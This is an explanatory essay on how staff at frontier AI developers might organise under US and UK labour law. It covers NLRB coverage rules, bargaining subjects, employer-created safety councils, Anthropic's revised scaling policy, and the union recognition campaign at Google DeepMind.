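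Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

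Both arguments deserve consideration, but the companies knew about competition when they made the pledges, and the pledges had value because keeping them might require sacrifices. Staff who had joined because of the pledges had no vote on the changes and no claim for breach.

A union contract probably wouldn't have contained either pledge, because American employers don't have to bargain over what they build. Even if Google had agreed to include its list in a 2018 contract, union contracts often last about three years, so the company could have refused to renew the promise in 2021. The voluntary pledge lasted more than twice that long. While the contract was in force, though, a union could have taken a breach to an arbitrator.

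Many Anthropic employees may have agreed with the change. A union there might have accepted it in return for concessions such as 60 days' notice of any further weakening and a written answer to staff objections. The gain would have been modest, but staff could at least have argued their case before the new policy took effect.

OpenAI has made some promises to public officials that it can't simply withdraw. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before letting the company restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring. One concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. Staff can't enforce this themselves, but an employee who sees a breach can report it to officials who can.

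### Who speaks for the staff

Before her dismissal, Wang guessed that she and the 1,385 other signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" made up about 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier developers. Even if she was right, nobody knows what the other 90 percent think, so organisers can say that many of them were afraid to sign and executives can say that they disagreed. After the dismissals, people outside OpenAI mostly sided with the researchers, but thezvi found no public comment from anyone still working there, so staff opinion was again unclear.

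When a union wins a secret ballot, both sides must accept the count. In the United States, the union then represents everyone in the bargaining unit, including those who voted against it. But the vote decides only whether staff want the union to negotiate for them. Someone who voted for it because of holiday pay may oppose any slowdown in training, so the union would need a separate vote to speak for staff on model releases.

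A union might lose a staff vote on a slowdown, or never win recognition, as at Rockstar Games. If a secret ballot had shown 30 percent of staff in favor of a slowdown, the July letter would have looked weaker than it did with a thousand names and no indication of what share of staff had signed. A company can already ask an outside firm to run such a ballot, but a union can hold one even when management doesn't want to know the result.

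### Scarce researchers and the costs of a union

Staff at AI developers have won a good deal without an independent union, including the end of Google's Maven contract and a halt to Greg Brockman's political donations. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says pressure on these companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. He credits journalists and campaigners as well as staff, and thinks they succeeded because many insiders want to do the right thing and companies fear that talented people will leave or refuse to join. A researcher whom competitors are eager to hire can get a meeting with the chief executive faster than most union officials can.

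A union also has drawbacks for its members. Dues are often between 1 and 2 percent of pay, which would be $5,000 to $10,000 a year for an engineer on $500,000 unless the union capped them. A first contract often takes more than a year to negotiate. American unions normally bargain for everyone in the bargaining unit, so a star researcher could be unable to negotiate her own terms. Actors and professional athletes avoid this with contracts that set minimum terms and let individuals negotiate for more, and AI researchers could do the same.

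The greater risk to safety is that elected union leaders follow members who care more about the next share sale than about a failed test. The union might also have to defend someone who actually leaked a model design. Some of the most outspoken people at these companies lead teams, and American law may class them as supervisors and exclude them from the bargaining unit.

Scarcity also has limits, even before AI systems can do more of the researchers' work, because it protects only people whom the company wants to keep. Balesni and Korbak had led one of the best-known papers in their field, and OpenAI said it was "deeply sad" to lose all three researchers. The three can probably find other jobs easily, but two months later they still have no independent ruling on why they lost their jobs at OpenAI.

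## Organising under US labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, the main American law on organising at work, protects union activity and other joint action by employees of private companies. An employee whose company punishes her for either must file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), normally within six months, because she can't sue under the Act herself. The NLRB's general counsel then decides whether to prosecute. Courts can't review a decision not to prosecute, according to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026).

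### Who the Act covers

The Act almost certainly covers the engineer who ran the failed weapons test. Her salary and shares make no difference, and the Act expressly includes professionals. Access to secret models doesn't exclude her either. Labour law does exclude "confidential employees", but these are mainly people who assist the managers in charge of labour relations.

Her team lead may have no such protection. The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, promote, discipline or direct others, or whose recommendations on these matters the company normally follows. A lead who only coordinates experiments probably still counts as an employee. If the lead decides her team's promotions, the company can usually dismiss her for signing a letter, even if the Act would protect an engineer who signed it.

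In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court confirmed a second exclusion, for managerial employees, who formulate company policy or use their own discretion in carrying it out. Six years later, in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University*, the Court ruled five to four that Yeshiva's professors were managerial because they in effect decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. The university therefore didn't have to bargain with their union. The majority added that professionals who only use their judgement on assigned projects are still covered by the National Labor Relations Act.

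This creates an awkward choice for AI researchers, because helping to write the safety framework could give them influence over it but remove their legal protection when they criticise it. Running a test and reporting the result is ordinary professional work, but sitting on a committee that sets the pass mark is closer to what the Yeshiva professors did, especially if the leadership nearly always accepts the committee's recommendations.

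The company would have to prove that the exclusion applies, and its argument would be much weaker if executives often rejected the committee's advice. There appears to be no ruling on AI researchers yet. A developer that wants them on such a committee could put a just-cause clause in their contracts, which would apply whatever their status under the Act.

A whole company can also fall outside the NLRB's jurisdiction. In 2024 the NLRB accused SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, of firing eight engineers for their part in an open letter criticising Musk. It dropped the case in early 2026 because the agency that oversees airlines and railways had claimed jurisdiction over SpaceX, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026). The agency did so partly because rockets travel through the air on their way to space. Workers under its jurisdiction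 have no equivalent protection for joint action, although the engineers are also suing under California law. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same reasoning extends to staff at xAI, Musk's AI company.

### Contractors and the Alphabet Workers Union

Many people who work for AI developers are employed by other companies. About 14,000 security guards at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies authorised a strike in September 2026, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The guards have a union, but staffing agencies such as Allied Universal employ them.

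Google's raters, who grade the answers of its search engine and chatbots, are closer to safety work. In 2023 Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by the contractor Appen, wrote to Congress that raters had too little time to check the chatbot's answers, which could make the chatbot dangerous. Appen soon dismissed him and several colleagues, citing business conditions, and the Alphabet Workers Union took their case to the NLRB. Google said Appen was responsible for its own employees. Stackhouse's complaint had a better chance of protection than one about the chatbot alone because it also concerned the pace of work.

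A contractor's staff can ask the NLRB to declare the client a joint employer, which is a company with enough control over the workers to be liable for their treatment and to have to negotiate with them if they unionise (Fortune, 2023). The Alphabet Workers Union tried this for a group of writers and designers who produce content for Google but work for Accenture Flex. The workers voted to unionise in October 2023, and the NLRB certified the union in November. Google refused to bargain.

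On 8 April 2026, in *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (2026), the NLRB ordered Google to bargain, two and a half years after the vote. Google planned to appeal. The law itself causes part of the delay. Weykamp (2026), in *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*, explains that a company can't challenge a certification directly in court, so it has to refuse to bargain and wait for the NLRB to rule against it.

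The Board imposed no fine and awarded the workers nothing for the lost time. One of its three members, David Prouty, would have made Google compensate them for any loss they could prove. Google also argued that it had not set wage and benefit standards for Accenture's staff since July 2024, which removed a main reason for treating it as their employer. The Board rejected this argument because Google raised it too late. If the argument succeeds in another case, a client could escape the duty to bargain by dropping standards that had helped the workers.

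The union's members on the Google Help team still got a first contract in December 2024 and were negotiating a second with Accenture when the Board ruled, according to NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*.

### Joint action and the link to work

Employees act in concert when two or more act together, or when one of them speaks for the others or tries to rally them. The Act protects concerted action for "mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that criticised anti-union legislation and a presidential veto of a minimum wage increase. The Supreme Court held that the Act protected them, although their employer controlled neither matter. But the Court warned that at some point the link to employees' interests becomes too weak for the Act to apply.

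Suppose staff write a letter about the failed weapons test. If they ask the company not to punish whoever reported the result, the Act very probably protects them. They also have a good chance of protection if they ask to delay the launch because the test team has worked three nights in a row. If they write only that the model could help someone build a weapon, they may have no protection. Organisers with a genuine complaint about their own work should therefore include it in the first version, since adding one after staff have been dismissed will convince few people.

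Google's dismissals over Project Nimbus raise the same problem. Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale. Google first dismissed 28 people. At the end of the month, the workers filed a charge with the NLRB alleging that Google had unfairly fired or suspended about 50 people, according to Claims Journal (2024). They sought reinstatement, back pay and a promise of no further retaliation, HR Dive reports.

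The workers have to show that the protest was about their work and that they carried it out in a protected way. Most of their demands concerned a customer. But India Today NE's *Google fires 28 employees protesting against its cloud-computing contract with Israel* reports that they had also asked Google to deal with a "health and safety crisis" among its workers, which is probably their best link to working conditions. Google's head of security called the sit-ins "extremely disruptive". The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that workers who seize an employer's premises lose protection. For shorter, peaceful protests, the NLRB considers factors such as how long people stayed and whether they stopped others from working.

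No ruling on the Nimbus dismissals appears to have been published as of the start of December 2026. The NLRB's docket page *Google/Alphabet* (2024) lists an open charge from June 2024 over dismissals for concerted activity, but doesn't mention Nimbus.

In a similar dispute, Microsoft fired two workers who had organised a protest at its headquarters against the war in Gaza. An NLRB attorney concluded that the firings were lawful because the protest wasn't clearly enough related to their work, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*. The attorney's memo doesn't bind the Board, but a charge can't proceed if the general counsel's office won't prosecute it.

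Under an earlier general counsel, the office took a broader view. Fortune (2021) reported that in September 2021 it was prosecuting Google over claims that the company had fired employees for protesting against its work with the US border agency. Both disputes were about a government customer, so the legal position of staff who object to such a contract is likely to depend partly on who is general counsel at the time.

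### Company secrets and criticism of the product

Employees may generally discuss their pay, workload and discipline with colleagues and outsiders, even if the company calls this information confidential. This right does not extend to trade secrets, and employees who take documents they had no right to open can lose protection. The design of an unreleased model is clearly a trade secret, but it is less clear whether the fact that nobody repeated a test is one.

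An employer can also use a security rule as a pretext. In 2019 Google dismissed Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, saying they had broken its data security policies. A year later, the NLRB's lawyers alleged that Google had spied on organisers and fired the two to discourage activism (Abril, 2020, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). Google denied wrongdoing and settled with Berland in 2021 on undisclosed terms. In such cases the Board looks at the company's motive, for example by asking whether the company enforced the rule against people who weren't organising. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October could raise the same question, but they would normally have to file a charge by early April 2027.

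Employees who publicly attack their employer's product also risk dismissal. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. The Court considered the technicians disloyal because the leaflets had no visible connection to that dispute.

Workers who publicly criticise their employer's product may lose legal protection even when the criticism is visibly connected to their working conditions. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minnesota who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. The NLRB sided with the workers, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the franchise could fire them for such a damaging attack on its food. AI staff who tell customers that a model is unsafe because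 its testers are exhausted would take a similar risk, and a private letter to the directors would be much safer.

### The Board's new majority

For about a year, until January 2026, the NLRB had too few members to decide cases. In August the Senate confirmed James Macy, which gave Republicans a majority of three to one, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026). By custom the Board overturns important precedents only with three votes, so the Republican members can now overturn them without Prouty, the only Democrat.

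The general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed the rulings she wants reversed in a memo of 26 August. Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, includes several that matter to AI staff:

- *McLaren Macomb* (2023) makes it unlawful to offer departing employees a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. OpenAI's old exit terms would have been hard to defend under this ruling, at least for staff who weren't supervisors or managers.
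- Under *Stericycle* (2023), a work rule is presumptively unlawful if it could reasonably discourage employees from acting together. Staff could use this against a vague ban on discussing "sensitive" matters with outsiders.
- *Miller Plastic* (2023) lets the Board consider all the circumstances when it decides whether one person's complaint was really a group complaint. A narrower test would hurt an engineer who speaks up alone at a staff meeting.

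These rulings still bound employers in mid-November, according to Legal 500. But National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026) reports that the new majority had already changed the rules on misconduct on 23 September. If an engineer swears at an executive while complaining about working hours, the Board now asks whether the company punished her for the swearing or for the complaint. Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB*, which takes the employers' side, expects nearly all the listed rulings to be overturned.

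### Certification

To get an election, a union normally needs signatures from at least 30 percent of the proposed bargaining unit. It wins with a majority of the votes cast. If the unit mixes researchers with non-professional staff, the researchers first vote separately on whether they want to be in it.

Most unions collect support from far more than 30 percent of workers and ask the employer to recognise them without a vote. Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing* describes two recent cases at Californian nonprofits. When the Internet Archive's workers asked for recognition, over 80 of the 124 eligible had signed up, and the workers filed for an election as a fallback. The Wikimedia Foundation refused a similar request, and its staff then voted for the union by 158 to 14.

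Under the NLRB's 2023 *Cemex* decision, an employer asked by a majority of workers to recognise their union must either do so or promptly ask for an election itself. If the employer then breaks the law seriously enough to spoil the election, the Board can order it to bargain anyway. A federal appeals court that covers California upheld the decision in 2026, but Carey wants the Board to abandon it. Without *Cemex*, an employer could refuse the request and leave the union to file for an election, and the usual remedy for a spoiled election would be to hold a new one.

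Winning a union election doesn't guarantee a contract. Andrias writes that the penalties for not bargaining in good faith are so weak that they barely exist. The Faster Labor Contracts Act, which the House of Representatives passed in June 2026, would send the parties to mediation after 90 days and then to an arbitrator who would set the first contract. Its prospects in the Senate are uncertain.

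### What the employer must bargain over

Once a union is certified, the employer normally can't change pay, hours or other working conditions until the two sides reach a deal or a genuine deadlock. In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court separated these mandatory subjects of bargaining from optional ones. Either side may raise an optional subject, and the contract may include it if both agree, but neither can hold up the agreement over it.

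In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company should have bargained with the union before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers, who did the same jobs in the same plant. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote separately that companies needn't bargain over decisions at the core of running a business, such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) concerned a cleaning and maintenance company that ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects on staff, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. The Court also gave "product type and design" as an example of decisions that affect employment too indirectly to require bargaining. A developer's lawyers would surely quote that phrase if a union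 demanded a say over a model release.

No court appears to have applied these cases to safety demands at an AI developer, so the classifications in this table are only a reasonable guess at how the Board would decide.

| Demand | Likely status | Reason | A version with a better chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-team staffing | Doubtful | Staffing affects workload, but the company will call it a choice of research priorities | A limit on the number of tests per engineer |
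| Whistleblower protection | Mandatory | It concerns discipline and dismissal | Not needed |
| Outside audits of models | Optional | They examine the product | Union access to records on testers' hours and workload |
| Limits on automating research jobs | Doubtful | The case resembles *Fibreboard*, but also Stewart's labour-saving machinery | Notice, retraining and severance pay, which are mandatory |
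| Veto over releases | Optional | A release is a product decision | No discipline for refusing to sign a test report the engineer believes is false |
| No military contracts | Optional | The choice of customers is a business decision | A right to transfer off a military project without losing pay |

The better versions mostly protect individuals, and a company could grant all of them and still release the model. But a union can offer to accept less on a mandatory subject of bargaining, such as a smaller pay rise, in return for a concession on an optional one.

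Demands about automation are probably the most promising of the doubtful ones. Andrias points out that Hollywood's writers and actors won rules on how studios may use AI with their scripts, voices and likenesses. Other unions have bargained for limits on surveillance and protection against job losses, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. A union at a developer could ask for advance notice before AI systems take over a research team's work. The notice would help staff look for other jobs and show them how quickly the company was automating its own research.

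### Staff councils created by management

A company that sets up an elected safety council to give staff a say can violate section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act. The section bars employers from dominating or financially supporting a labour organisation, and the legal definition includes any committee in which employees deal with the employer over working conditions. Congress wanted to stop companies from creating unions they controlled to keep independent ones out.

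Electromation, a maker of electrical parts in Indiana, set up several committees of employees and managers in 1989 to discuss subjects such as attendance bonuses and pay. The company decided each committee's subject and size. In 1992 the NLRB ruled that the committees were unlawful because they were labour organisations under the company's control. The ruling didn't require proof that Electromation wanted to harm a union. Letting employees elect the members wouldn't necessarily have made the committees lawful, because the company would still have controlled their existence and agenda.

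Several designs have a good chance of passing:

- Management briefs staff, runs surveys or collects individual suggestions, and doesn't negotiate with a group over the answers.
- The council discusses only tests, thresholds and releases, and stays away from workload, discipline and pay. These subjects are probably outside the definition, though it would be hard for members to discuss a rushed test without mentioning the testers' hours.
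- The council makes decisions itself. In 2001 the NLRB allowed employee committees at a Crown Cork & Seal can factory because the company had handed them real authority over production and safety, so they weren't making proposals to management.
- Staff create the body, write its rules and pay for it. The company may talk to it and let members meet during paid hours.

The third design conflicts with the Act's rules on who is covered. If a council can really stop a release, its members look more like the Yeshiva professors and may lose the Act's protection. For most developers, the easiest option is probably the second design with a written rule that complaints about working conditions go elsewhere.

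The practical risk is modest, because the NLRB acts only if somebody files a charge, and the usual remedy is an order to dissolve the council. Staff who value the council may never file a charge, but a union trying to organise the same company might well do so.

### Scott Alexander's informal unions

In November 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposed that safety-minded researchers organise without seeking certification. He wrote that the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was already supporting interested employees and looking into ways to do more. He thought two employees behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough for legal protection, and that most of their power would come from the shortage of skilled researchers.

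US labour law can protect staff who act together even if they have no certified union. In NLRB v. Washington Aluminum (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop. The protection doesn't cover supervisors and managers. One writer thinks a company would have to negotiate if a "dozen top AI researchers" threatened to leave, but many of them probably lead teams and so may not be protected. The group's purpose must also be connected to its members' work.

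Alexander argues that many safety issues have such a connection, including whistleblower protection, audits, safety-team staffing and the automation of research. He is mostly right, because the Act protects campaigns on more subjects than an employer must bargain over. Staff may well be protected if they petition for a larger safety team, even if the company can refuse to discuss it. He also accepts that "AI might destroy the world" probably wouldn't count as a complaint about working conditions, which fits the limit in *Eastex*.

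His case against certification is weaker. He writes that a certified union is more restricted in campaigning on causes unrelated to work. A certified union can still campaign on such causes, although it can't make the employer bargain over them. An informal group that deals with management over working conditions is already a labour organisation under the Act, so many of the legal limits on union pressure would also apply to it.

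Alexander also gives little weight to the fact that a company can ignore an informal group and has no duty to give it information. Yet he wants these groups to hold companies to their promises and to find out how much computing power goes to safety, which even a certified union might not be able to demand.

Alexander thinks legal protection matters less than the embarrassment and loss of talent a company would suffer if it fired dozens of researchers. OpenAI's dismissal of three well-known researchers in October shows that a company may accept some of both, though three is far fewer than dozens. Alexander also thinks AI systems could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. The Accenture workers waited two and a half years for an order to bargain, so if he is right, a dismissed researcher might win her case after her job had disappeared.

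A new group could reduce these risks by choosing its first demand carefully. It could ask for a written promise that the company will not punish anyone for reporting a skipped test. This demand is clearly about working conditions, and a chief executive could sign the promise the same week. Engineers who supervise nobody should present it, since the Act protects them but may not protect their team leads.

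## Union recognition in the UK and the Google DeepMind case

An American union can win its election and then wait years for the employer to bargain, as the Accenture workers did. In Britain, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) can impose a bargaining procedure that courts will enforce, but the procedure only has to cover pay, hours and holidays. Google DeepMind's London staff want a union mainly because they object to military contracts, so this limit could make recognition less useful to them.

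### From the request to a bargaining procedure

The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition* explains the rules that apply in England, Scotland and Wales to applications received on or after 30 October 2026.

1. The union asks the employer in writing for recognition and names the bargaining unit. The employer has ten working days to reply. If it agrees, it has recognised the union and the procedure ends.
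2. If the employer refuses outright or doesn't reply, the union can go to the CAC. If the employer refuses but offers to negotiate, the two sides get another 20 working days, which they can extend. The employer can also propose help from Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. A union that rejects this proposal, or leaves it unanswered for ten working days, can't apply to the CAC.
3. The union applies, and a panel of three takes the case: a chair, someone with experience of representing employers and someone with experience of representing workers. The panel has ten working days to accept or reject the application. At least 10 percent of the unit must belong to the union, the union must hold a certificate of independence, and the employer must have at least 21 workers.
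4. The two sides have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the panel decides within another ten. It considers where people work, what they do and what each side wants, but the unit must above all be compatible with effective management.
5. The panel tests support. If more than half of the unit belongs to the union, the CAC normally declares the union recognised without a ballot. It must still hold one if it thinks a ballot would be good for industrial relations, or if it has credible evidence that many members don't want the union to bargain for them.
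6. If there is to be a ballot, the CAC gives ten working days' notice and then appoints an independent body to run it. That body has 20 working days to hold a secret vote by post, at the workplace or both. The employer and the union normally share the cost equally.
7. After a win, the employer and the union have 30 working days to agree on how they will bargain, and another 20 with the CAC's help. If they still disagree, the CAC imposes a procedure. A court can order either side to follow it, and anyone who ignores the order is in contempt of court.

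The imposed procedure makes the company meet the union and answer its claims. It doesn't make the company accept them.

The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) can extend most of these deadlines, and a disputed case can take more than a year. The Communication Workers Union (CWU), one of the two unions at DeepMind, applied on 15 May 2025 to represent staff at Apple's shop in Cambridge. The CAC accepted the application and settled the bargaining unit by the end of June. The union and Apple then argued for months about access to staff and alleged unfair practices, according to the CAC's *Recognition Decision* (2026). All 88 workers voted, 17 for the union and 71 against, and the case ended on 1 June 2026.

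### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed

The Act made it easier to start a case. Previously, a union had to show at the outset that 10 percent of the unit were members and that most of the unit would probably favour recognition. This explains why Unite the Union told Google staff, in an undated petition, that it needed to show majority support. An application made in November 2026 needs only the 10 percent membership, and ministers can lower that figure.

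The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) accepted most applications even in the year to March 2026, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). But unions had little reason to apply before they had enough signatures, so the change may matter most for campaigns that would previously have waited.

Unions also get access to the workplace earlier. Previously, employers had to give access only once the CAC had decided on a ballot, and at Apple the two sides were still arguing about access two months after the CAC gave notice of one. Now a union can request access within five working days of the CAC accepting its application. If the two sides don't agree within 20 working days, the CAC sets the terms. The union should prepare its request in advance, because the CAC can't extend the five-day limit.

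The rules on unfair practices are stricter too. Once the CAC has accepted an application, neither side may threaten workers, pay them to vote a certain way or put undue influence on them. A union that complains no longer has to show that the conduct was likely to change anyone's vote. The CAC can order a new ballot, or declare the union recognised without a ballot if the employer disobeys its orders.

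Only people who were in the bargaining unit on the day the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) received the application can vote, so a company can't outvote the union by hiring 200 engineers during the campaign.

### The ballot in a unit of 1,000

Under the old rule, a union needed a majority of the votes cast and yes votes from at least 40 percent of the bargaining unit. In a unit of 1,000, that meant at least 400 people had to vote yes, however few voted no. The new rule requires only a majority of those voting.

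| Votes cast | Yes | No | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 930 | 230 | 700 | Union loses | Union loses |
| 900 | 480 | 420 | Union wins | Union wins |
| 700 | 390 | 310 | Union loses | Union wins |
| 510 | 260 | 250 | Union loses | Union wins |
| 390 | 390 | 0 | Union loses | Union wins |
| 300 | 151 | 149 | Union loses | Union wins |

The union wins with 390 votes to 310, or 56 percent, but it would have lost under the old rule, which required 400 yes votes. Abstentions used to help opponents by making that number harder to reach, but an opponent who abstains now has no effect on the result.

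The first row has roughly the same proportions as the November vote at Rockstar Games, where turnout was 93.2 percent and about a quarter of voters supported the union, which would have lost under any turnout rule. The row with 510 votes is close to the minimum DeepMind's organisers hope for. They told Steinhorn they want more than half of the office to vote and a majority of voters to support the union.

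In a bargaining unit of 1,000 people, a union that won a recognition ballot by 151 votes to 149 would have the same legal rights as one that won by 600 to 100. But it would have far less influence over matters the company isn't legally required to discuss, because executives could point out that 849 people hadn't voted for it. Organisers who want to raise military contracts or model safety therefore still need a high turnout.

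A union that loses its bid for recognition can't apply again for substantially the same bargaining unit for three years. Once a union is recognised, the employer can't formally try to remove it for three years.

### Prospect's access to Google's offices

A union can now request access to a workplace without seeking recognition. Since 30 October 2026, the union and employer have had eight weeks after a request to agree on terms, and the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) can set them if they don't agree. The rules allow weekly access in principle, in person or online, and a company that persistently refuses can be fined up to £500,000, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *顺应新劳工法 谷歌英国允许工会进入办公室招募会员* (2026). The CAC took on 23 new members in July to help with the changes, according to its *CAC Expanded to Support Employment Rights Act Changes* (2026).

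Google announced its access agreement with the union Prospect on 2 November, three days after the new rules took effect. Prospect can contact staff online and hold sessions about union membership at Google's offices, including King's Cross in London. Google told Kelly that it had made the agreement to comply with the new law and wanted to preserve "respectful, direct dialogue" with its staff. Prospect's general secretary, Mike Clancy, hoped other technology companies would see relations with unions as normal. Prospect had already reached a similar agreement with Meta, which has about 5,000 staff in Britain.

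The Google agreement covers about 7,000 people, including YouTube staff, but not DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is likely, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, which relays a Guardian report. Prospect wants to recruit enough members to seek bargaining rights over pay, flexible work and the introduction of AI.

The agreement doesn't block the DeepMind application. The CAC must reject an application if another union already has bargaining rights for even one worker in the unit, but access to an office isn't a bargaining right. Rival applications could be a bigger problem, because the CAC must reject both if two unions apply separately for overlapping units and each has 10 percent of its unit as members. The CWU and Unite avoid this by applying together, though they have to show the CAC that they will cooperate.

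### The DeepMind campaign from April to December 2026

DeepMind staff began to organise in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, according to a WIRED report that Bot Mutiny summarises. In April 2026 the CWU's members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, and the union said 98 percent had voted in favour. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that Google was close at the time to its deal with the US Department of Defense, which some workers called "not a responsible partner".

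That figure is very weak evidence of what DeepMind's staff as a whole want. People who join a union usually want it to represent them, and the CWU published neither its membership nor the turnout. If 100 members voted and 98 were in favour, the yes votes would come from less than a tenth of a bargaining unit of 1,000. Semafor's headline, *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026), was therefore misleading. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was right in the sense that nobody had yet asked all the staff.

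On 5 May the unions announced a letter to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, requesting recognition of the CWU and Unite. One software developer told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that hundreds of employees had signed two petitions, but management had ignored both and given "non-answers" at staff meetings. The developer said that if negotiations failed, staff would discuss a research strike, in which they would stop improving Gemini.

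Google replied on 19 May, the last of its ten working days if it received the letter on 5 May, and made its answer public the next day. A spokesperson said it had declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). But it offered to meet the unions through Acas. The Communication Workers Union presented the same reply as "an historic first" in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) notes that the offer also delayed any application to the CAC.

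The 20 working days for these talks would normally have ended in mid-June, but the unions didn't apply to the CAC until November. The unions and Google disagree about what happened in between. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that Google had left the talks to personnel and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, said the company had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

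The two sides may be describing different negotiations. The formal request covers pay, hours and holidays. Personnel staff can discuss those subjects, but they can't cancel a contract with the Pentagon.

The CWU and Unite filed their application on Thursday 12 November. The easier rules had been in force for less than two weeks, which may have influenced the timing. The same day, the organisers emailed all of DeepMind's UK staff and asked them to vote in a ballot they expected "in the coming months".

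WIRED saw the application and put the unit at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. That figure is better than Steinhorn's 1,200, which appears to describe the whole London office. DeepMind has to give the CAC a list of everyone in the unit, and the CAC tells the unions how many people are on it, so an exact figure should exist by now. It isn't clear whether "product-focused" includes the people who test models for dangerous capabilities. If it doesn't, the unions wouldn't represent them.

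The company can still argue for a different bargaining unit, and a larger one could end the case. Suppose the unions have 150 members among 1,000 staff, or 15 percent. If the panel decides on a unit of 1,600 and none of the extra 600 are members, membership falls to 9.4 percent and the application fails.

At the start of December, it is not certain that a ballot will take place. Steinhorn writes of an "upcoming union election", but the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) appears to have published neither a decision to accept the application nor a date for a vote. The ten working days for a decision on acceptance ended on 26 November, unless the panel extended them, as it often does. For a group of security and reception staff, the CAC took from 23 July to 21 August to reach that decision (*Acceptance Decision*, 2026). If every later stage at DeepMind took its full time and nobody asked for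 an extension, the ballot would take place around late February 2027.

The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an earlier application by the same two unions for recognition at Google UK. If the CAC had accepted it for substantially the same staff, the three-year bar would block the new application. The page lists no acceptance decision, which suggests that the unions withdrew before acceptance or that the CAC rejected the application. Neither would trigger the bar, and the unions probably would not have applied again if they expected it to block them.

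The result of a ballot is hard to predict. The CWU lost badly at Apple's Cambridge shop, and Rockstar's staff turned down a union after it had held four months of talks with management. DeepMind's staff have a political grievance that those workers lacked, but some who dislike the military contracts may not want a union to negotiate their pay. Employees told Steinhorn that management at first called unions undemocratic but had since become "timid", partly because of bad publicity over its lifelong non-disparagement clause. Her sources support the union, so opponents in the office might describe the mood differently.

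### What a recognised union could win on military work

The campaign has four main demands, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The campaign wants Google to end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military, restore its commitment not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, create an independent ethics oversight body, and let individuals refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

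None of these concerns pay, hours or holidays. Management's argument that staff can't negotiate over contracts and technologies is correct about what the CAC can impose, but the law lets a union and an employer bargain over any other subject they both accept. For example, the deal Rockstar's staff voted down also covered pensions and generative AI, according to Multiplayer.it's *I dipendenti britannici di Rockstar Games hanno votato contro l'accordo di sindacalizzazione*.

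The dispute is mainly over whether the unions can persuade Google to discuss subjects it could lawfully refuse to discuss. Their chances vary considerably by demand.

The right to refuse work has the best prospects. British law counts discipline and the allocation of work among the normal subjects of collective bargaining, although the CAC can't impose talks on them. Part of the demand also concerns pay. The union could require Google to negotiate over a rule protecting the bonuses of staff who refuse such work, for example an engineer with a £30,000 bonus who declines to adapt Gemini for a military customer. Google could still reject the rule.

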